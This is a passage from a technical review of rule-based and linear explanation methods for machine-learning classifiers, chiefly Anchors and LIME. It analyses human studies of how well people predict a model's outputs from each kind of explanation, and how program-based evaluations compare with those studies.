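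CORELS does not explain the boosted trees, and it performed somewhat worse than they did. On held-out simulations, 89% of the clusters it selected contained a black hole, but it found only 46% of the clusters that contained one. Still, its rule suggests that better features, such as the ratio of the two radii, could shorten the explanations Anchors gives.

### Choosing between weights and a rule

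Bobek and Nalepa observe that existing rule-based explainers produce overcomplicated explanations at linear boundaries. In 2022, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët proposed APE, a method that examines the decision boundary near x and gives a linear explanation if a linear model suits that part of the boundary, and a rule-based one otherwise. This makes sense for the voting example, but neither kind of explanation would work for parity.

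A linear explanation can also have some of the properties of a rule. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) allow at most k features to have a weight and require the contributions to add up exactly to f(x). In their example of a borrower who pays 8% interest, her low debt subtracts 3 percentage points and her short credit history adds 11. A rule naming the same two features would not show that they work in opposite directions.

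Such an explanation applies to every input with the same weighted sum as x, so it has a definite coverage, unlike a LIME chart. Suppose x has 60 ones in the vote of 101 features. With equal weights on all features, the explanation applies to every input with 60 ones, about 1.3% of all inputs, and has no exceptions. The 16-condition anchor covers 0.0015%. However, the linear explanation uses all 101 features, more than any reasonable limit k would allow.

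For neural networks, finding the best explanation of this kind is at least as hard as Wäldchen and colleagues' problem. The proof replaces features with the parity of k + 1 copies, so that k weights give no information about them. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise an easier quantity, the error of the linear model on altered inputs. They prove that the error they care about, the average difference from f(x) among inputs with the same weighted sum, is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times as large, where σ determines how closely D concentrates around x. For k = 5, the factor is 32 if D is uniform and about 1.27 at σ = 3. But at σ = 3, an altered input with 20 features differs from x in fewer than one on average, so the strong guarantee covers only a very small neighbourhood. In their experiments, the new methods had a lower error of this kind than LIME. They did not compare their methods with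 Anchors, because Anchors returns a set of features and not a linear function.

Alibi records the precision of the shorter rules that led to the final anchor, and these values can hint at whether a rule or a set of feature weights explains the prediction better. In the vote of 101 equal features, precision rises slowly, from 0.54 after one condition to 0.70 after five, 0.85 after ten and 0.96 after 16, and weights are the better choice. If one feature has 21 votes, precision reaches 0.98 with the first condition, and the rule is enough. If precision stays near the base rate for several conditions and then jumps, the prediction probably depends on a combination of features. Repeating the search with a wider beam is then worthwhile, since some of the earlier conditions may be unnecessary.

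## Whether people predict a model better from rules than from feature weights

A program can compute a rule's precision and coverage, but finding out whether the rule helps readers understand the classifier f better requires testing people. Researchers usually test this through *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on a new input. This is harder than naming the features that mattered, which a person can do by repeating the explanation, because predicting f on unseen inputs requires having learned something that carries over to them.

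*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the test, building on a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *forward simulation*, the participant sees a new input and predicts the output of f, such as whether the bank's software will give a 30-year-old clerk a loan of 4,000. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input, f's output for that input, and an altered version of the input, then predicts the output for the altered version. For example, the participant might see that the software refused a 22-year-old and predict whether it would also refuse the same applicant at 26.

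Accuracy is enough to score participants' predictions when they must always answer. If they may say "I don't know", the score has two parts, how often they answer and how often those answers are right, and an explanation method can improve one while making the other worse.

### Twenty-six students who could say "I don't know"

In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME by testing 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The test used the adult dataset, the rcdv dataset on people released from prison, and a computer system's answers to multiple-choice questions about two photographs.

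For the tables, each student first looked through ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the output of f for ten random test records. The student predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Everyone used anchors on one dataset and LIME on the other. For the photographs, half of the students had LIME for the first and anchors for the second, and the other half had the reverse. They predicted the system's answers to 20 questions before the explanation and 20 after, choosing from five possible answers. The explanations were similar in size, with at most five terms for LIME and one to five conditions for anchors.

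The students were to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision in this study is the share of their predictions that matched f, and perceived coverage is again how often they made one. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases that they got right, and the rest of the perceived coverage is the share they got wrong. All figures except the seconds are percentages:

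| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 43.6 | 36.0 |
| adult | one from LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| adult | one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| adult | two from LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 | 70.6 | 7.9 |
| adult | two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 | 54.5 | 7.8 |
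| rcdv | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 | 52.8 | 10.7 |
| rcdv | one from LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 54.3 | 1.1 |
| rcdv | one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| rcdv | two from LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 | 46.0 | 17.1 |
| rcdv | two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 43.5 | 1.9 |
| first photograph | none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 15.3 |
| first photograph | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 30.4 |
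| first photograph | anchors | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 2.2 |
| second photograph | none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 9.7 |
| second photograph | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| second photograph | anchors | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 | 27.0 | 0.3 |

The last two columns are exact if the paper pooled everyone's predictions, and approximate if it averaged over students.

On the adult data, students predicted the model correctly on about 43% of cases, both without an explanation and with one anchor. They were wrong on 36% of cases without an explanation but made no wrong predictions with the anchor, which helped them recognize when not to make a prediction. Students given one LIME explanation were right more often, on about 61% of cases, but were wrong on about 28%.

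In all six comparisons in the table, students with anchors made fewer wrong predictions than students with LIME, but also fewer correct ones. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give users higher precision for less effort. That is mostly correct about precision, but precision leaves out the cases for which a student had no answer.

Even on precision, anchors did not always beat LIME. After one explanation on the rcdv dataset, both groups were correct on about 98% of the cases they answered, and the LIME group answered more than twice as many. After two explanations on the adult dataset, the LIME group was slightly more precise, at 89.9% to 87.4%.

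On the adult dataset, the second anchor raised perceived coverage by 19.2 percentage points, with right answers rising by 11.4 points and wrong ones by 7.8. If the students still made no mistakes on the kind of case they had answered before, they were right on only about 59% of the additional cases. Exceptions to the rules are unlikely to explain all the errors, since at τ = 0.95 about one prediction in twenty should fail, and the students got one in eight wrong. Some of them probably applied the rules to records that did not meet every condition, or combined two rules into a general impression of the model. The paper notes the lower accuracy but does not explain it.

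These percentages also come from few people. If half of the students saw anchors for the adult data, they faced about 130 records after the first anchor and answered about 56 of them, all correctly. Establishing a precision of 0.95 for a single rule required 59 unanimous queries, so 56 correct answers are just short of enough. That calculation also assumes independent answers, but each student gave several. The round without explanations always came first, so practice may have contributed to the later improvement, although it can't explain a difference between anchors and LIME in the same round.

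### What a wrong prediction costs

Which group did better depends on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose a right prediction earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong prediction costs c points. For the adult data after one explanation, the two groups tie when

60.9 − 28.3 · c = 43.1

which gives c = 0.63. Anchors are better if a mistake costs more than about two thirds of what a right answer is worth. For rcdv after two explanations, anchors are better as soon as c exceeds 0.16, and for the two photographs the limits are 0.41 and 1.1.

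The other two comparisons favour LIME unless the penalty for a mistake is very large. After one explanation on rcdv, the penalty would have to be about 59 points for anchors to win. After two on adult, it would have to be about 200, because both groups were wrong about equally often and the LIME group was right more often. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct prediction, each method wins three of the six comparisons.

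An auditor who must certify how a model treats a group of customers should care more about wrong predictions than about cases no rule covers, and can query the model for those cases. Knowing when not to guess is less useful to someone who must act on a guess every time and can't query the model.

### Checking conditions and adding weights

Students predicted faster with anchors than with LIME explanations in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. On the adult dataset, they needed 13.0 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 with one LIME explanation. Many said anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights, which they had to combine, especially when there was more than one explanation.

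Part of the reason is that a reader can stop at the first condition that fails. If each of five conditions holds for half of all records, independently, the average number of conditions to check is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 1.94

so even a five-condition rule takes fewer than two checks for a typical record. With five weights, the reader has to look up all five features and add the contributions, unless the first few are so large that the others cannot change the result. The saving has a drawback, since this rule applies to only one record in 32, and most of the quick checks end in "I don't know".

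Time per correct prediction is a fairer comparison. If the reported seconds are averages over all cases, including those the students declined to predict, students took about 30 seconds per correct prediction on adult after seeing one anchor and about 47 after seeing one LIME explanation. By this measure, they were faster with anchors in five of the six comparisons. The exception was rcdv after one explanation, where they took 60 seconds with anchors and 45 with LIME.

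The study does not separate the effort of reading a rule from the value of the information in it, and it gives no results by rule length. A different design can separate the two. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments such as one by Lage and co-authors from 2019, in which participants answer comprehension questions about a set of rules that contains everything needed for a perfect score. Any mistake or delay then comes from reading and applying the rules, not from gaps in them. Such a test can show how much an extra condition slows people down, but not whether an anchor gives them enough information to predict f.

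### A test in which everyone must answer

Hase and Bansal's experiment also compared LIME and Anchors, together with three other methods, but it differed from the 2018 study in four ways:

- The inputs that participants had to predict were not the ones they had seen explained. Some earlier studies had used the same inputs for both, which makes the task trivial for a method like LIME that displays the predicted probability.
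- Participants first saw the same examples without explanations, and Hase and Bansal measured the change from that baseline.
- The classifier was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half. The tabular model had an accuracy of 83.5%, so on ordinary data a participant who knew the true answers could have predicted it 83.5% of the time without understanding it. On the balanced inputs, the same strategy succeeds half the time.
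- Participants had to predict every input. Hase and Bansal chose this so that very narrow explanations would not have an advantage.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took 39 tests in total, each with one method and one dataset, and gave 2,166 responses. One dataset contained short excerpts from film reviews, which a type of LSTM classified. The other was the Adult dataset, which a neural network with two layers of 50 units classified.

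In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without referring back to the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test had no learning phase. Participants predicted the model's outputs for altered inputs, first without explanations and then while seeing explanations of the original inputs. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction.

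The table gives accuracy before the explanations in per cent and the change after them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The rows for film reviews and adult combine both kinds of test, and the other two rows combine both datasets:

| Responses | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 62.67 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 |
| adult | 70.74 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
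| forward tests | 69.71 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +0.86 ± 10.48 |
| counterfactual tests | 63.13 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |

The interval excludes zero only for LIME on the adult data. Every interval for anchors includes zero, so Hase and Bansal found no clear evidence that anchors helped on either kind of data or in either kind of test.

The result does not establish that anchors are useless, or that LIME is better. On the adult data, the interval for anchors runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6. The gap between the two methods is 6.2 points, and if we treat the two estimates as independent, its own margin of error is

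√(8.83² + 8.58²) = 12.3

so the gap could easily be due to chance. Only a few people tested each combination of method and dataset, and Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide.

LIME's success is less certain than the interval suggests. Its p-value was 0.014, but ten combinations of method and dataset were tested. If none of the ten had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would still be about 13%. The composite method showed participants LIME's weights together with an anchor and two other explanations, yet it changed accuracy on the adult data by only 0.33 points. Four explanations at once may have been too many to use, or the gain from LIME alone may have been partly luck.

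Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, since participants faced the same inputs both times. But in the forward test participants also studied the examples a second time, and there was no control group that did this without explanations. Studying the examples again could have helped all participants, though probably not much, since several methods showed almost no gain.

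One test item shows how an anchor can fail in a counterfactual test. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor applies only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict the new label. The right prediction was "negative". Across all methods, 7 of 13 participants got it right after seeing explanations, and no method improved on its earlier score. LIME did no better than the anchor because it gave every word in its list a tiny weight, which suggested that changing the words would not matter.

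An anchor that no longer applies is still weak evidence that the prediction changed, because half of the alterations in the test changed the prediction and few of those can have left the anchor intact. Participants knew this proportion and could have reasoned this way, but doing so requires an inference that isn't part of the rule. A counterfactual rule like those LORE produces would have been a more natural aid, but LORE was not among the five methods.

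### Rescoring the 2018 results

The studies seem to disagree, with a large advantage for anchors in 2018 and none in 2020. We can test how much of this comes from the option to abstain by replacing every "I don't know" in the 2018 data with a random guess. On the tables, a guess is right half the time, and on the photographs, with five possible answers, a fifth of the time. After one anchor on adult, for example, students would have been right on 43.1 + 56.9/2 = 71.6% of cases. Rounded to whole per cent, the results are:

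| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult, one explanation | 54 | 66 | 72 |
| adult, two explanations | 54 | 81 | 73 |
| rcdv, one explanation | 71 | 77 | 62 |
| rcdv, two explanations | 71 | 64 | 71 |
| first photograph | 37 | 47 | 43 |
| second photograph | 35 | 51 | 42 |

With forced guesses, LIME is ahead in four comparisons and anchors in two, so neither is clearly better any longer. On adult, the only dataset both studies used, LIME leads by 81% to 73% after two explanations. In the 2020 study it led by about 82% to 76%, with forward and counterfactual tests combined. The tests and their inputs differed, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they no longer contradict each other.

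The exact values are uncertain because the students might have guessed better or worse than at random. Some of them declined cases on which they had a reasonable hunch, and guessing from those hunches would have helped the anchor group more than the LIME group, because the anchor group declined more often. Still, abstention is the only difference between the studies whose effect we can estimate from published numbers, and that effect is large enough to account for most of the apparent disagreement.

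Three other differences may also have mattered, but the data do not show how much. The first is memory. Students in 2018 worked with one or two explanations, while participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test had to remember 16 and could not look back. Some of them reported that this was difficult. In the earlier simulation, an anchor for a neural network of the same design covered 7.6% of the adult test records on average. If 16 such anchors overlapped only by chance, the share of records that satisfy at least one would be

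1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁶ = 0.72

Someone who remembered all 16 rules and guessed on records that none of them covered would be right about 83% of the time on ordinary records, well above the accuracy that participants reached. Real anchors overlap more than this calculation assumes, so the actual figure would be lower. Nobody can be expected to memorise 16 rules, though, and it is easier to remember a tendency that appears in many LIME charts, such as a positive weight for education.

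The second difference is that the test inputs were balanced, which raised the model's error rate on adult records from about one in six to one in two. Classifiers often make mistakes near the decision boundary, where anchors are long and rarely apply, so anchors may have applied to fewer records in the balanced test. Balancing also removed the benefit of guessing the true label. That strategy probably helped people in 2018, which would explain why students without explanations were already right on 83% of their rcdv predictions.

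Finally, the examples came from different procedures. Hase and Bansal did not use submodular pick, which chooses explanations that together cover many inputs. They note that both LIME and Anchors might have done better with it in the forward test.

A study could settle the main question with little effort by asking participants to predict the model's output on every case and then rate their confidence in each prediction. Researchers could then score the same answers with and without the cases on which participants were unsure.

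Both experiments also tested classifiers that are small by present standards. The results about effort probably carry over to newer systems, because applying a two-condition rule takes the same effort whatever model made the predictions. The results about accuracy may not carry over. The more often a model is right, the more easily people can predict it by answering the question themselves, so an explanation helps mainly when the model is wrong.

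### Preferences are a poor guide

In a poll at the end of the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two thought they would be more precise with LIME, but they too had been more precise with anchors.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME scored higher than Anchors on both the film reviews (4.78 to 3.86) and the adult dataset (5.36 to 4.99). This is compatible with the 2018 result, because most of Hase and Bansal's participants used only one method, while every student in 2018 had used both and could compare them. People may find anchors easier to apply and still feel that a list of weights shows more about why the model made a prediction.

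The ratings did not predict who would succeed. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct counterfactual prediction for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables. These intervals are consistent with a modest relationship in either direction, so ratings cannot substitute for a test of prediction.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those who saw none, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations, which state why the system decided as it did. Yet people were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more. Participants also understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about continuous quantities. When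 LORE and Anchors are applied to tables, many of their conditions are thresholds such as "age ≤ 25". This result suggests that the condition "job = clerk" would be easier to use, even if both narrow down the inputs equally well.

The way an explanation is displayed may also affect results. Software can draw the same SHAP feature weights as ordinary bars, as a waterfall plot whose bars add up step by step, or as a force plot that shows all contributions along one line. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues note that waterfall and force plots convey more information than bars, such as the fact that the contributions add up, but may be less simple. Comparing a printed rule with a chart of weights therefore also compares their formats, and a poor chart could make the rule look better than it is.

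### Decisions made with the model's help

Many people who receive an explanation want to use the model's output as advice for their own decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, rather than to predict that output. For them, a good explanation should lead to accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

An anchor gives only indirect help in judging whether a prediction is correct. Its precision is the chance that f repeats its prediction, not the chance that the prediction is true. A doctor who took the lung-cancer rule's precision of 0.96 for the probability that the patient had died would trust the model far too much, since the classifier was right for only 78% of patients. A rule can expose a bad prediction if its conditions are absurd, as when a question-answering system replied "banana" to almost any question containing "What".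 But the rule "no education beyond high school → low income" looks just as sensible for someone with a high income, so it doesn't reveal that the model is wrong about that person.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 participants to each accept or reject eight loan requests. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and others also saw an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals.

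Participants were more accurate overall with counterfactual explanations, although they found them less understandable. When the AI was right, they also relied on it more and reported less mental effort with these explanations. They were no more accurate with feature-based explanations than with the other forms of assistance. They relied on the AI significantly more when its stated confidence was high. This suggests that a precision figure shown beside a rule, such as 0.97, might persuade readers more than the rule's conditions do, but the experiment did not test that.

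Relying more on an AI's advice helps only when the advice is right. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment, by Cau and other colleagues, in which people too often followed the AI when it was confident but wrong. They did so more with explanations based on similar examples than with explanations based on features or rules. In their summary, Cau and Spano do not report an advantage of rules over features.

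Cau and Spano also tested whether people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition, make better use of explanations. People high and low in this trait did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups looked at the loan's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and confidence last. A lender could not easily use a test of this trait to decide who should receive rules and who should receive weights.

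### Trained programs in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few methods. Chen and colleagues propose screening explanations with a program first. Their method, SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model, called an agent, to answer the question participants would be asked, using the information they would be given. The agent's accuracy on new cases measures how much useful information the explanation contains.

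To check the idea, they trained agents to predict a classifier's output with LIME, with Anchors and without explanations, and set the results beside Hase and Bansal's:

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| none | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The three conditions rank in the same order for agents and people, which Chen and colleagues take as support for their method. This support is weak, because a random order would match one time in six and the human difference between LIME and Anchors was within the margin of error.

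The agents also had an easier task, because each received the explanation of the same input whose class it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided this. If the weights are those of a model fitted to f near that input, an agent has little left to learn, so a score of 100% is unsurprising. The human column also combines forward and counterfactual tests on the adult data, although Chen and colleagues present it as forward simulation.

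Chen and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence because they include new data from people as well as results from agents. In one experiment, agents predicted whether the output of f would rise if a certain feature increased. With 100 training examples, they were right 99.2% of the time with LIME and between 57% and 58% of the time with SHAP, a third method or no explanation. The researchers then recruited 20 people online for each condition. Those with LIME were right 69.4% of the time, while the other groups were right between 41% and 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

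In the other experiment, people had to detect whether someone had filled in missing values in the training data with an average. They answered correctly 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME, and the agents again predicted which method would do better. An explanation that works for one question can therefore fail for another, even when both methods produce feature weights. Neither human experiment included rules, so the results don't show whether an agent would correctly predict how useful an anchor is.

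An agent is most useful for ruling methods out. If a program that has studied 1,000 examples cannot extract the answer from an explanation, people are unlikely to do so. But people may still fail where an agent succeeds, as the gap between 99.2% and 69.4% shows. Chen and colleagues recommend relying only on large differences between agents and following up with people, because an agent has no cognitive biases and is unaffected by how the information looks on a screen. An agent also does not tire of adding up weights, so a test with one would not detect the saving in effort that was the most consistent advantage of anchors in 2018. If the agent had to answer every case, the test would also miss the other advantage, which was teaching people when to say "I don't know".
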